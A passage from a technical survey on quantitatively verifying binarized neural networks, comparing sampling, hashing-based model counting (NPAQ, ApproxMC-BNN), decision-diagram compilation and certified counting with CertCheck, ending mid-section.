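The analyst doesn't know p in advance, but can keep sampling until the 20th failure and divide 20 by the number of inputs tried. The same Chernoff bounds show that this estimate also meets NPAQ's default guarantee, and it takes about 20/p samples on average.

Sampling is also practical at a tighter tolerance. At ε = 0.1, the second bound determines the sample size, which rises to 691/p, or about 460,000 samples for the lowest trojan rate. The largest network in the NPAQ study has about 50,000 one-bit weights, which fit into roughly 800 words of 64 bits, so 10,000 inputs per second on one processor core is a conservative assumption. At that speed, 460,000 samples take 46 seconds.

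### Which published counts needed hashing

NPAQ finished 91 trojan and income counts, and in 90 of them the reported rate was at least 0.15%. Sampling would have given the same guarantee for each of these 90 with at most about 15,500 inputs, or under two seconds of computing. The exception is the income share reported as 0.00%. If the true share is just below 0.005%, sampling needs about 470,000 pairs, and if it is zero, sampling cannot prove that it is.

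The robustness queries are small enough to check completely. The largest set has about 75 million images, although Baluta and colleagues describe the set of images within a few flips as too large to test one by one. At 10,000 images per second, testing them all takes 2.1 hours and gives an exact count, whereas NPAQ timed out after 24 hours on 21 of the 120 five-flip queries. Enumeration is also better than sampling when a set contains fewer than about 23 failures, because the formula then gives a sample size larger than the number of inputs, as it does for the image of a 0 in the table.

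Sampling or enumeration could therefore have produced almost every number in the NPAQ study with a small fraction of the computation. The study shows that the formulas and the counter work, but not that its applications need hashing.

### Testing a threshold instead of estimating a rate

PROVERO, introduced in 2020, uses sampling to decide whether a violation rate p is at most a user-chosen threshold θ. Three of its four developers had also worked on NPAQ. With probability at least 1 − δ, PROVERO returns "yes" if p is at most θ and "no" if p is above θ + η. It has no guarantee for rates between θ and θ + η.

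Estimating p to the required accuracy would answer the question but can take a very long time. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, Baluta, Chua and colleagues calculate that it takes over 55 million samples, or more than 1,000 hours on a graphics processor for a large image classifier. Most of those samples are unnecessary if p is far from 10%. When p is 30%, PROVERO needs only 4,246.

PROVERO saves samples by first testing between rates that are far apart, because these tests need fewer samples. With a threshold of 10%, it starts by comparing 0% with 10% and 10.1% with 100%. If neither test gives an answer, it halves both gaps, comparing 5% with 10% and 10.1% with about 55%, and continues towards the threshold. It compares 10% with 10.1% only when the true rate is very close to 10%, and that test takes about as many samples as direct estimation. PROVERO divides δ by the largest number of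 tests it might run, which keeps the overall error probability within δ.

The team tested PROVERO on 38 ordinary networks, 33 for handwritten digits and five for photographs, with between 3,000 and 50 million hidden units. They ran 36,971 queries, each limited to 10 minutes for the digit networks and about 33 minutes for the photograph networks. Fewer than 5% of the digit queries and 2% of the photograph queries were inconclusive. NPAQ could not run on any of these networks because they were not binarized and were too large. ERAN, a leading tool for proving that no adversarial input exists, timed out on all five photograph networks.

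PROVERO treats the network as a black box, so it works with any architecture, including networks that use randomness when predicting. It also accepts any input distribution that a program can sample from. For example, an analyst could add realistic sensor noise to real images without the extra variables that weighted hashing needs.

PROVERO doesn't give the user a count, and its permitted error is a fixed amount instead of a proportion of the rate. For most digit queries, the team used θ = 0.01% and η = 0.1 percentage points, which took about 80,000 samples on average. With these settings, a "yes" rules out only rates above 0.11%, so a set of 75 million images could still contain up to about 83,000 adversarial ones. PROVERO also can't show that one network's rate is a thousand times lower than another's if both are well below η.

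The rates PROVERO measures seem related to how easily an attacker succeeds. For each image, the team compared the largest perturbation at which PROVERO still put the share of adversarial inputs below about 0.1% with the smallest perturbation at which a standard attack worked. Across the 38 networks, with 25 images per network, the correlation averaged 0.86 for one attack and 0.84 for another. This is some evidence that the share of failures among random inputs is informative even when the concern is a deliberate attack.

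### Compiling a network into decision diagrams

Exact counting is possible when the network and the input region are small enough to turn into a binary decision diagram, a branching graph in which every path ends at 0 or 1. The diagram stores identical parts only once, so a small diagram can represent a very large set of inputs. Encoders can also use these diagrams for single neurons.

The three-input network from earlier outputs 1 when x3 is 1 and at least one of x1 and x2 is 1. Its diagram needs three nodes. The x1 node comes first and goes to the x3 node if x1 is 1, and to the x2 node otherwise. The x2 node goes to the x3 node if x2 is 1, and to 0 otherwise. To count, a program works backwards and gives each node the average of its two branches. The x3 node gets 1/2, the x2 node gets 1/4 and the x1 node gets 3/8, so the network outputs 1 for three of the eight inputs.

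*BDD4BNN* builds the diagrams for a real network layer by layer:

1. Build a diagram for the input region, such as all images within three flips of a reference.
2. Turn each neuron constraint in the layer into a diagram. A constraint requiring k of n literals takes on the order of k(n − k) nodes.
3. Join the diagrams of the layer's neurons, keeping only the input patterns that can actually reach that layer.
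4. Connect the result to the diagram for the earlier layers, and finish with one diagram for each label.

Restricting each layer to reachable patterns is essential. Only 5,051 inputs are within two flips of a 100-pixel image, so the first layer can produce at most 5,051 different outputs, however many neurons it has. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe BNNQuanalyst, an improved version of the tool, in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*. For a network with hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons, BNNQuanalyst built the diagrams for two flips in 0.4 seconds with the reachable-pattern restriction and ran out of time after eight hours without it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tried to build diagrams from NPAQ's finished formulas, where the layers are no longer separate, but this timed out even for two flips.

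### Diagrams compared with NPAQ

Zhang and colleagues ran both tools on 360 robustness queries, using four networks, 30 images and distances of up to two, three and four flips. BNNQuanalyst finished all 360 and NPAQ finished 294 within eight hours each. Where both finished, BNNQuanalyst was between 3 and 2,389 times faster on average, depending on the network, the distance and the number of processor cores.

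The table shows average times for the images that NPAQ finished, with BNNQuanalyst running on a single core. The last column is calculated from an assumed rate of 10,000 inputs per second.

| Inputs; neurons per hidden layer | Flips | NPAQ | BNNQuanalyst | Testing every input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100; 100 | 2 | 317 s | 0.8 s | 0.5 s |
| 100; 100 | 4 | 4,090 s | 707 s | 409 s |
| 100; 100, 50 | 4 | 5,197 s (28 of 30 images) | 1,285 s | 409 s |
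| 784; 50, 50, 50, 50 | 2 | 14,355 s (16 images) | 9 s | 31 s |
| 784; 50, 50, 50, 50 | 4 | 22,538 s (3 images) | 10 s | 18 days |

For the two 100-pixel networks in the table, compiling is slower than testing every input. At four flips, the first network's diagram has about 625,000 nodes on average, for a set of 4.1 million images. A third 100-pixel network, with hidden layers of only 50 and 20 neurons, took 68 seconds to compile at four flips, about a sixth of the time needed to test every input. Compiling is far more useful for the 784-pixel network, which has narrow layers and nearly 16 billion inputs within four flips. The 10 seconds reported for that network come from three easy images, and the average over ten images was 74 seconds.

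Compilation also slows down more than hashing as the region grows. On the first network, going from two flips to four made NPAQ about 13 times slower and BNNQuanalyst about 900 times slower. At five flips, BNNQuanalyst on one core averaged 17,156 seconds and failed to finish two of ten images, so NPAQ may well be competitive there.

If the region is the whole input space, the limit is much lower. BNNQuanalyst handled a network with 36 input bits, whose diagrams had 153 million nodes, but failed on one with 64. The income queries have 66 bits and the trojan queries have 96 free bits, so BNNQuanalyst probably can't replace hashing for either, though sampling can.

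In the new comparison, all 294 of NPAQ's estimates were within 20% of the exact count, which also resolves most of the doubt that *BDD4BNN* raised about NPAQ's accuracy. *BDD4BNN* counted a variant as adversarial if its label differed from the correct digit, while the new comparison counts it as adversarial if its label differs from the network's own label for the original image. NPAQ's formulas evidently use the second definition, so the large errors reported in 2021 probably came from the mismatch. Under that definition, images the network already mislabels don't automatically inflate NPAQ's averages.

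### What else a compiled diagram provides

Building the diagrams takes nearly all the time. Once they are built, counting takes less than five seconds on average, even for the largest diagrams in the comparison with NPAQ, and further questions about the same region take little extra computation.

Each label has its own diagram, so the analyst can see which mistakes a network makes. For one network, most adversarial variants of an image of a 0 get the label 2, and most variants of a 5 or a 9 get the label 4. For the same image of a 9, no variant within two flips gets the label 0, 1 or 2. NPAQ would need a separate count for each label.

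The diagrams also give two kinds of exact explanation, which hold only within the chosen region. A prime implicant is a minimal set of pixel values that guarantees a label. Essential features are the pixel values shared by every input with that label. Neither has the exceptions that counting revealed in ANCHOR's rules.

Weighted counts need no new variables. If a bit is 1 with probability 3/8, the program weights the bit's 1 branch by 3/8 and its 0 branch by 5/8 instead of averaging them equally.

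*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) applies symbolic counting to another kind of model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. It compares its approximate tool, XCount, with ApproxMC and an exact counter called Ganak. XCount had negligible error on most of the queries that Ganak finished and scaled better than exact counting.

### When hashing is worth its cost

Hashing has a clear advantage when failures are extremely rare and the region is too large to enumerate. Within NPAQ's 24-hour limit, a sampler testing 10,000 inputs per second could measure rates down to about one in 37 million. Measuring a rate of 2^−40 would take 81 years. The number of solver calls in a hashing run depends very little on the rate, and Baluta and colleagues found no strong relation between the rate and NPAQ's running time.

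A hidden trojan could produce such a rate. Suppose an attacker's trigger sets 40 pixels of a 100-pixel binary image to fixed values, and the analyst has a clean copy of the network but doesn't know the trigger. A random image contains the trigger with probability 2^−40, so sampling would almost certainly miss the difference between the two networks. A formula requiring the two networks to give different labels would have about 2^60 solutions. It is unknown whether a SAT solver could find them in reasonable time, and no one appears to have published a BNN count that uses hashing on a case like this.

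Solver-based methods can also prove that there are no failures. If N random inputs all pass, an analyst can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Downing, Eiers and colleagues show this difference in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*. Their counter handles networks that use several-bit numbers by working through the possible cases for each neuron, without hashing. On 114 queries with no misclassified inputs, it proved there were none in 56 seconds on average. Their version of the sampling tool PROVERO used its full 30 minutes and narrowed the rate only to a range about 0.2 percentage points wide. In another query, the counter found exactly 374 misclassified inputs among 2.95 billion. Estimating that rate to within a factor of 1.8 would take about 184 million samples.

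Complicated input rules are another reason to use a solver. Sampling uniformly from a Hamming ball is easy, but if only one random bit pattern in a billion satisfies the rules for a valid record, a simple sampler discards almost everything it draws. A hashing-based counter adds the rules to the formula instead.

An analyst can quickly find out whether hashing-based counting is needed by sampling first. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar procedure for ordinary networks, starting with a fast approximate method and running an exact analysis only if the estimated rate is below 1%. For a BNN, the cutoff could be far lower, because a million samples take less than two minutes and are enough to measure any rate above about 0.002%.

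## How large a network can be counted

In 2019, Baluta and colleagues ran NPAQ on 84 networks, the largest with 51,410 parameters. Most later work has made counting faster on the same networks instead of showing that it works on larger ones.

### NPAQ's results

NPAQ had one processor core, 4 GB of memory and up to 24 hours for each of its 1,056 formulas. It finished 1,025 of them (97.1%). It finished about 984 within the first 12 hours and 41 of the remaining 72 in the next 12, so some of the 31 that timed out might have needed only a little more time.

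The table gives the sizes of the image networks and the timeouts for each architecture's 264 formulas. The paper gives the smallest and largest parameter counts, and the other two follow from the layer sizes.

| Network (neurons per hidden layer) | Parameters | Timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (50, 20) | 6,280 | 0 |
| 1 (100) | 11,110 | 0 |
| 3 (100, 50) | 15,660 | 4 |
| 4 (200, 100, 100) | 51,410 | 27 |

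Baluta and colleagues conclude that depth affects performance. But network 4 is also more than three times as large as any other, so these results can't separate the effect of depth from that of network size. The size of the count mattered little.

### Where the time goes

NPAQ takes at most a minute to write a formula, so nearly all the running time goes to the solver. A single yes-or-no query is usually quick. On 960 robustness formulas, a solver that Yang and colleagues built in 2025 took about a second on average, and at most 75 seconds, to find a misclassified input or prove that none existed.

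Counting takes hundreds of such calls, and the added XOR constraints make most of them harder. In each cell it counts, the solver must also prove that it has found every solution by ruling out all the remaining inputs.

Enlarging the input can slow counting even if the number of weights stays the same, because it lengthens the XOR constraints, and long constraints are especially slow to work with. A constraint on a 100-pixel image contains about 50 bits, but on a full-size MNIST image with 784 free pixels it would contain about 392.

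Encoding the network as clauses also makes counting harder because it adds many variables. Network 4 has 100 input bits and 400 hidden neurons, and a robustness query needs nine comparisons between classes, so about 500 variables are enough to describe the problem. NPAQ's largest formulas had 3.5 million, nearly all of them helper variables for adding up each neuron's inputs. For example, if 60 of a neuron's 100 inputs are 1 and its threshold is 50, its output is 1, but the solver has to derive this through a long chain of helper variables.

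### Keeping each neuron as one constraint

A solver can avoid the helper variables by storing the neuron constraint itself and counting its literals. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* describes MiniSatCS, a SAT solver that works this way. It keeps running totals for each neuron and updates them whenever it sets one of the neuron's inputs.

Let t be the number of literals the solver has made true and u the number it has not yet set. For a neuron with threshold k, four rules cover every possible deduction:

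- If t reaches k, the output must be 1.
- If t + u falls below k, the output must be 0.
- If the output is 1 and t + u equals k, all the unset literals must be true.
- If the output is 0 and t equals k − 1, all the unset literals must be false.

The table applies them to the first hidden neuron of the three-input network, v1 ⇔ x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2.

| What the solver knows | t | u | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
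| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | 2 | 1 | v1 = 1 |
| x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 | 0 | 1 | v1 = 0 |
| v1 = 1 and x1 = 0 | 0 | 2 | x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 |
| v1 = 0 and x1 = 1 | 1 | 2 | x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 |
| x1 = 1 only | 1 | 2 | nothing |

If a rule forces a value that contradicts one already set, the solver has reached a conflict. It then records a clause that prevents it from repeating the combination of values that caused the conflict.

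The last row shows that the solver still can't deduce anything about the inputs from an unknown output, which is the weakness described earlier. Direct counting makes each deduction take much less computation, but it doesn't make more deductions possible.

The time saved can still be very large. On one convolutional network for MNIST, MiniSatCS took 0.3 seconds per image on average, while MiniSat, the ordinary solver it extends, took 159 seconds with the network encoded as clauses. This test covered only 40 images and a network trained to be easy to analyse. Jia and Rinard also checked only whether a misclassified input exists, whereas a hashing-based counter needs a solver that can also handle XOR constraints.

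### Combining neurons with XOR constraints

Yang and Meel (2021), in *Engineering an Efficient PB-XOR Solver*, built such a solver, LinPB, and a counter on top of it, ApproxMCPB. "PB" stands for pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. Two of them describe a neuron without any helper variables. For the neuron in the table, they can be written as

x1 + x2 + x3 + 2·¬v1 ≥ 2 and ¬x1 + ¬x2 + ¬x3 + 2·v1 ≥ 2.

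If v1 is 1, the first inequality requires at least two inputs to be 1, and the second holds automatically. If v1 is 0, the second requires at least two inputs to be 0, and the first holds automatically.

An XOR constraint can also be written as a linear equation. For example, x1 + x2 + x3 − 2t = 1, where t is a new variable that is 0 or 1, holds exactly when an odd number of the three inputs are 1. A counter that rewrote every XOR constraint this way solved nearly 200 fewer formulas than ApproxMCPB, which handles them by Gaussian elimination.

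Adding Gaussian elimination to an existing pseudo-Boolean solver barely helped at first. That version counted 804 of 1,076 benchmark formulas within 5,000 seconds each, while the clause-based ApproxMC4 counted 802. The solver was making every possible inference from the linear inequalities before it processed any XOR constraint.

Yang and Meel explain the problem with a chain of variables in which each 0 forces the next variable to be 0. Suppose the chain has 300 variables, and XOR constraints require an odd number of ones among the first three, among the next three, and so on. Setting x1 to 0 also sets x2 and x3 to 0, which violates the first XOR constraint, but the solver sets the other 297 variables to 0 before it checks that constraint. It then deduces that x1 must be 1, undoes everything and goes through most of the chain again. In total it makes about 15,000 deductions, compared with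 about 400 if it checked the XOR constraints after each new value.

Checking XOR constraints earlier raised the number of counted formulas to 892, but the checks themselves took a lot of time. The best version went back to checking them late, but whenever an XOR constraint contributed to a conflict, the solver saved the relevant consequence as an ordinary linear inequality so it could detect the same situation quickly the next time. This version counted 912 formulas, including 117 that ApproxMC4 could not, and missed only seven that ApproxMC4 counted.

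On almost all the formulas, ApproxMCPB was between 1 and 100 times faster than ApproxMC4, and the speed-up didn't depend on the number of solutions. When both programs used the same random seed, they also gave the same estimates. These matching estimates are good evidence that NPAQ's translation of neuron constraints into clauses preserves the count. They don't test the earlier step of calculating each neuron's threshold, because both encodings use the same threshold formula.

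### One solver for clauses, neurons and XORs

ApproxMC-BNN, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a solver that handles clauses, XOR constraints and whole neuron constraints together. It applies the four counting rules above and checks the XOR constraints after each new value, so it avoids the delay that slowed the first version of LinPB.

The solver also records shorter explanations of conflicts than MiniSatCS. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 50, the solver has set its output to 0, and 70 of its inputs are already true. MiniSatCS records a clause that includes all 70 inputs. Any 50 of them are enough to cause the conflict, so the new solver includes only 50, which lets the clause rule out more combinations. On yes-or-no queries, the new solver was about twice as fast as MiniSatCS.

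Yang and colleagues compared five counters on 960 robustness formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds and 4 GB of memory per formula. Their reported average time counts each unfinished formula as 10,000 seconds. The last column gives the average without that penalty, for finished formulas only.

| Counter | How it represents a neuron | Formulas counted | Average time when finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
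| ApproxMC-BNN | one neuron constraint | 868 | 188 s |
| ApproxMCPB | two linear inequalities | 816 | 284 s |
| ApproxMC | clauses | 770 | 774 s |
| Ganak (exact) | clauses | 424 | 1,505 s |
| PBCount (exact) | linear inequalities | 0 | none finished |

ApproxMC-BNN leaves 92 formulas uncounted, compared with 190 for ApproxMC. Both programs use the same counting algorithm, so this is strong evidence that keeping neurons whole helps.

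The gap between ApproxMC-BNN and ApproxMCPB is harder to interpret. ApproxMCPB dates from 2021, when ApproxMC needed nine rounds at the default settings. The 2023 rounding method reduced this to three. If ApproxMCPB still ran its original algorithm, some of the 52 extra formulas may come from running fewer rounds rather than from how the solver represents neurons.

The comparison also doesn't show that ApproxMC-BNN can count formulas that earlier tools couldn't. In 2019, NPAQ finished 934 of its 960 robustness formulas, though with a 24-hour limit, about 17 times the limit in the comparison. No published test has run ApproxMC-BNN with a 24-hour limit on the 26 formulas that NPAQ didn't finish.

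### What the 960 formulas test

Yang and colleagues took their benchmark from the NPAQ study, whose robustness experiments produced exactly 960 formulas. If the benchmark contains the same formulas, 600 of them cover at most 5,051 inputs each. These are all 480 formulas for the adversarially trained networks and 120 of those for the original networks. The other 360 are split evenly between three, four and five flips.

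A program that tests 10,000 inputs per second, the rate assumed earlier, would finish each of those 600 queries in about half a second. Ganak counted 424 formulas in total, so it must have failed on at least 176 of the 600, even with 5,000 seconds for each.

Testing every input would also take less than seven minutes for each query with three or four flips. This method would therefore finish 840 of the 960 formulas within the limit, more than ApproxMC or ApproxMCPB and only 28 fewer than ApproxMC-BNN. At 16,000 inputs per second it would finish all of them, and every count would be exact.

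The benchmark is therefore useful for comparing solvers, but we can learn little from it about the problems that require hashing. About seven XOR constraints reduce a two-flip query to a short list of solutions, whereas a trojan query may need 90. Yang and Meel's 2021 tests included trojan and fairness formulas, and their speed-up held for both small and large counts. So ApproxMC-BNN may well be faster on those formulas too, but nobody appears to have published that test.

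Yang and colleagues tested networks no larger than NPAQ's. They say that earlier solver-based methods could handle only toy-sized BNNs with hundreds of neurons and a few layers, but the largest network in their own benchmark has 400 hidden neurons in three layers.

The benchmark indicates that the 0.00% NPAQ reported for one income query is probably an exact zero and not a small number rounded down. Yang and colleagues found that 125 of the 960 robustness formulas have no solutions. The study of weighted counting found 126 such formulas among all 1,056, which leaves one among the trojan and income formulas. It can't be a trojan formula, because NPAQ reported a positive count for 55 of them, and in the other five cases some triggered test images got the attacker's label. The remaining formula must therefore be that income query.

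### Training networks that are easier to count

Changing the network can save much more time than changing the solver, if the people who train it agree to the change. Narodytska and colleagues did this in 2020 with the sparse networks mentioned earlier. During training, they set a weight to zero whenever its underlying real value was close to zero. In some versions they also added an L1 penalty, a standard way to push weights towards zero.

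They also tried to make neurons "stable". A stable neuron gives the same output for every input a query allows, so the encoder can replace it with a constant. During training, the program calculated bounds on each neuron's sum and penalized the network when the bounds had different signs. On average, about 40% of neurons became stable.

The table gives their results for MNIST. The last two columns are for queries that let each pixel's brightness change by up to 5 levels, and the final column covers only images known to have a misleading variant.

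| Training | Non-zero weights | Accuracy | Variables per formula | Counted within 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 623,000 | 96.5% | mostly too large to encode | not reported |
| Sparse | 32,000 | 96.4% | 63,000 | 71% |
| Sparse and stable | 32,000 | 95.9% | 42,000 | 70% |
| Sparse with L1 penalty | 20,000 | 96.0% | 8,000 | 100% |
| Sparse and stable with L1 penalty | 20,000 | 95.2% | 11,000 | 95% |

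The sparse networks lost little accuracy, and on two harder image datasets they were more accurate than the ordinary ones. On digits with photographic backgrounds, for example, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 78.2%.

Narodytska and colleagues compare their ten-minute time limit with NPAQ's 24-hour limit, but the two teams asked different questions. Small changes in brightness leave many input bits fixed, so some of the speed-up comes from the smaller set of inputs rather than the sparser network.

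Training for stability can also make a network less robust. At the same brightness limit, 13 of 100 images had a misleading variant on the sparse network with the L1 penalty, compared with 43 on the version that was also trained for stability. An engineer who trains a network to be easy to count should therefore check whether failures have become more common.

Jia and Rinard found that where the zero weights are matters as much as how many there are. In a convolutional network, Narodytska and colleagues' method removed most weights from the large fully connected layer but only 16% and 38% from the two convolutional layers, which account for most of the computation. Jia and Rinard's BinMask, which learns separately which weights to keep and what sign each should have, removed at least 83% of the weights in every layer.

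They also added a penalty that moves neuron thresholds away from the middle of their range. If a neuron with 100 inputs has a threshold of 50, the solver has to assign at least 50 inputs before it can determine the output. If the threshold is 4, four true literals can be enough. The table shows how each change affected yes-or-no queries on 40 images.

| Network and images | Change in training | Accuracy | Average solving time |
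| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, MNIST | BinMask instead of the earlier sparse method | 97.56% to 97.53% | 965 s to 0.0004 s |
| Small, CIFAR10 | BinMask instead of the earlier sparse method | 52.76% to 50.09% | 381 s to 0.3 s |
| Large, MNIST | Threshold penalty added to BinMask | 99.01% to 97.05% | 2,201 s to 0.3 s |
| Large, CIFAR10 | Threshold penalty added to BinMask | 53.51% to 42.35% | 3.3 s to 0.05 s |

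The speed-ups are enormous, although the last one cost 11 percentage points of accuracy. (The time of 2,201 seconds is an underestimate, because 60% of those queries reached the one-hour limit.)

These networks were also less robust than comparable ordinary networks. The small MNIST network provably kept the right label for 36% of test images under brightness changes of up to 30% of the full range. For an ordinary network with the same layers, which another team had trained for robustness, the figure was 81%. Jia and Rinard attribute the gap to the lack of a good method for training robust BNNs.

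### Beyond 50,000 weights

The largest networks in published counts by hashing have roughly 50,000 non-zero weights, both for NPAQ's dense networks and for the sparse ones. Yes-or-no queries have been answered for larger networks. Jia and Rinard's large MNIST network has about 2 million weights, judging by its layer sizes, and about 240,000 of them are non-zero.

Even small hardware designs can exceed the counting limit. The 2026 chip design for classifying nerve signals has 65,536 binary weights in a single layer, more than NPAQ's largest network has in total.

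Memory no longer has to be the obstacle. If a solver stores neurons whole, a network with a million weights needs a list of about a million literals, or a few megabytes. The search is harder, and its difficulty depends on the inputs as well as the network. In the comparison with BNNQuanalyst, NPAQ finished only three images at four flips on a network with 784 input bits and about 47,000 weights. It had finished 26 of 30 on network 4, which has slightly more weights but only 100 input bits, though the time limit there was 24 hours instead of eight.

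Yang and colleagues suggest binarized vision and language models as future targets for their method. These models are far larger, and many use attention layers, which multiply activations by each other as well as by fixed weights. A neuron constraint can't express a product of activations directly, so the encoder would need an extra variable for each product.

Better encodings could help with the search. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) use linear inequalities much like those in LinPB, but give them to an integer programming solver, which looks for the best whole-number solution. Such solvers first allow fractional values to get a quick bound on the answer, but for BNNs this bound is usually too loose to be useful because each inequality contains a large constant that switches it on or off.

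Kim and Luedtke tighten the bound by working through the network one layer at a time, solving small problems to find facts that hold for every allowed input, such as that a certain neuron always outputs 1. This let them verify networks against larger changes to the input than earlier integer programming methods could in the same time.

They only check whether a misclassified input exists, but a counter could use the same facts. Adding a statement that is true for every allowed input removes no solutions, so it doesn't change the count, and it leaves the solver fewer neurons to determine. Narodytska and colleagues' encoder already does this for stable neurons, using simpler bounds.

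## Checking that a reported count is correct

Even a correct implementation of ApproxMC can return a wrong count with probability up to δ, so a wrong count doesn't prove that the program has a bug. Usually nobody knows the exact count to check against, since knowing it would make the estimate unnecessary.

Deterministic programs are easier to check than randomized ones. A SAT solver that finds a solution can print it, and anyone can substitute it into the formula. A solver that finds none can print a proof that none exists, which a much simpler program can check line by line. Meel, Chakraborty and Akshay (2023), in *Auditable Algorithms for Approximate Model Counting*, argue that no meaningful certificate of this kind can exist for a single run of a randomized counter, so they studied deterministic approximate counters.

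Meel and colleagues started from Stockmeyer's algorithm, whose certificate is a set of m hash functions that each sort the solutions into 2^m cells. Every solution must be alone in its cell under at least one of the functions, which is possible only if there are at most m·2^m solutions. Checking this requires a solver for a harder class of problems than satisfiability. Meel and colleagues reduced the size of the check from on the order of n² log² n variables to n log n, where n is the number of input bits. For 100 bits, ignoring constant factors, this is a reduction from about 440,000 variables to 660. But the counter itself has to solve harder problems, and the approach has not yet produced a practical program.

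### Checking a run against its random bits

Tan and colleagues found a way to check the randomized counter. Its guarantee depends on chance only through the random bits that choose the XOR constraints. Once those bits are fixed, each round has one correct number of constraints and one correct estimate, so a checker given the same bits can confirm that the counter followed the algorithm. The checker can't detect whether the bits led to an inaccurate estimate, but a mathematical proof bounds how often that happens.

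A certified count takes three steps:

1. A trusted source produces random bits. Each XOR constraint over n variables needs n + 1 bits and each round needs n − 1 constraints, so nine rounds on a 100-pixel image take 89,991 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.
2. ApproxMCCert, a modified version of ApproxMC, counts with these bits and writes a certificate.
3. A separate program, CertCheck, builds the same XOR constraints from the same bits and checks the certificate. It prints either the count or an error.

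The mathematical proof needs to be done only once. Tan and colleagues wrote it in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written by people. They proved the (ε, δ) guarantee for tolerances up to 1 and derived CertCheck from the same proof. The proof works for any Boolean constraint that can be combined with XOR constraints, so it did not have to be redone for neurons.

### What the certificate contains

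For each round, the certificate gives the number m of XOR constraints at which the search stopped. It also lists enough solutions to reach the threshold with m − 1 constraints, and all the solutions that remain with m constraints. A short opening part covers formulas with too few solutions to need XOR constraints.

CertCheck adds clauses that exclude the solutions in the second list and uses an outside solver to prove that the resulting formula is unsatisfiable. Together, these checks catch every possible error in a round.

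| Error in the certificate | Why CertCheck rejects it |
| --- | --- |
| A listed solution is false | It violates the formula or an XOR constraint |
| One input appears twice with different helper values | The two entries agree on the projection set |
| m is too large | Too few solutions exist after m − 1 constraints to fill the first list |
| m is too small | More solutions exist after m constraints than the second list may contain |
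| A solution is missing from the second list | The remaining formula is satisfiable, so no valid proof exists |

Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a formula about placing two pigeons in five holes, which has 180 solutions. At ε = 0.8, the threshold is 73. The first round's certificate lists 73 solutions after one XOR constraint and 51 after two, which gives an estimate of 51 × 4 = 204. The median estimate after nine rounds is 46 × 4 = 184.

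The certificate omits most of the solver's work. ApproxMC may try many values of m before it finds the right one, but the certificate only has to show that the final value is correct. Adding constraints can only remove solutions, so m is correct if at least 73 solutions remain after m − 1 constraints and fewer than 73 after m. Each round therefore needs only one proof of unsatisfiability. The number of rounds, and therefore of proofs, grows with log(1/δ) and doesn't depend on the number of variables or ε. At δ = 0.2 there are nine rounds. The number of listed solutions does depend on ε, but each can be checked by substitution.

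### What the checker guarantees

The theorem about CertCheck covers any program that produces certificates, however faulty. If the random bits are uniform and the outside proof checker never accepts a satisfiable formula, then

Pr[CertCheck accepts and prints a count outside N/(1 + ε) to N(1 + ε)] ≤ δ.

For a given set of random bits, CertCheck can accept only the count that a perfect run of the algorithm would produce. A faulty counter can cause more reported errors, but it can't make CertCheck accept more wrong counts, because CertCheck accepts a wrong count only if a perfect run with the same bits would also produce it.

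This theorem would hold even for a counter that produced only invalid certificates, because CertCheck would reject them all. Tan and colleagues therefore also proved that if the counter produces a valid certificate for every possible set of random bits, CertCheck prints a count within the tolerance with probability at least 1 − δ.

The bound of δ applies to all runs, including failed ones, so the error rate among accepted counts can be higher than δ. Suppose a counter crashes on half of all possible random bit strings, and CertCheck accepts the results for the other half. If every string that leads to a wrong count is in the accepted half, up to 40% of the accepted counts could be wrong at δ = 0.2. This matters little when nearly every run ends in an accepted certificate, but it is a reason to report failed runs.

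### Proving that no solutions are left

Proofs in the standard formats for SAT solvers consist of clauses. To check a new clause, the checker assumes that all its literals are false and follows the consequences through earlier clauses until it reaches a contradiction. These formats are poorly suited to XOR constraints, because an XOR constraint on 50 variables takes 2^49 clauses without helper variables, and the proofs become very long even with helper variables.

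Tan and colleagues added proof steps that work directly on XOR constraints. A proof can derive an XOR constraint from clauses, add two XOR constraints, or derive a clause from an XOR constraint. In their example, the clauses "x1 or x2" and "¬x1 or ¬x2" imply that exactly one of x1 and x2 is true. Another constraint requires an odd number of x1, x2 and ¬x3 to be true. Adding the two XOR constraints cancels x1 and x2, so ¬x3 must be false. But the formula also contains the clause ¬x3, so it has no solutions.

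With the new steps, CertCheck verified 1,018 certificates in a large test, compared with 623 for the best of three earlier proof methods. The proofs were on average 30 times smaller than that method's.

Reducing a count to lists and proofs of unsatisfiability also avoids a problem described in *Proof Logging for Projected Enumeration (and Counting?) Problems in VeriPB* (McCreesh, Nordström and colleagues, 2026). SAT solvers often simplify a formula in ways that preserve at least one solution but not all. In the formula "a or b", for example, a never appears negated, so a solver may set it to 1, which reduces three solutions to two. This would invalidate a proof that the formula has exactly three solutions, but it is safe in a proof that a formula has none, because if the original had a solution, the simplified version would too.

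### Results and faults found

The test covered 1,896 formulas from areas such as circuit analysis and program synthesis, with 5,000 seconds and 16 GB of memory for each tool. ApproxMC counted 1,211 of them, and ApproxMCCert counted 1,202 and wrote their certificates, so producing certificates takes little extra work. CertCheck fully verified 84.7% of the certificates, covering 54% of all formulas. It ran out of memory on 138 certificates and out of time on 46. When it succeeded, it took on average 4.6 times as long as the counting.

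Certification also rules out some of the methods that speed up counting. The 2024 proof doesn't cover preprocessing, sparse XOR constraints or the rounding method that reduced the number of rounds. With preprocessing and rounding, the uncertified counter solved 1,787 of the same formulas. Without rounding, a high confidence level such as δ = 0.001 takes 117 rounds at ε = 0.8. Each round needs its own proof, although separate processors could check the proofs in parallel.

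The project exposed four faults that neither the developers nor users had reported:

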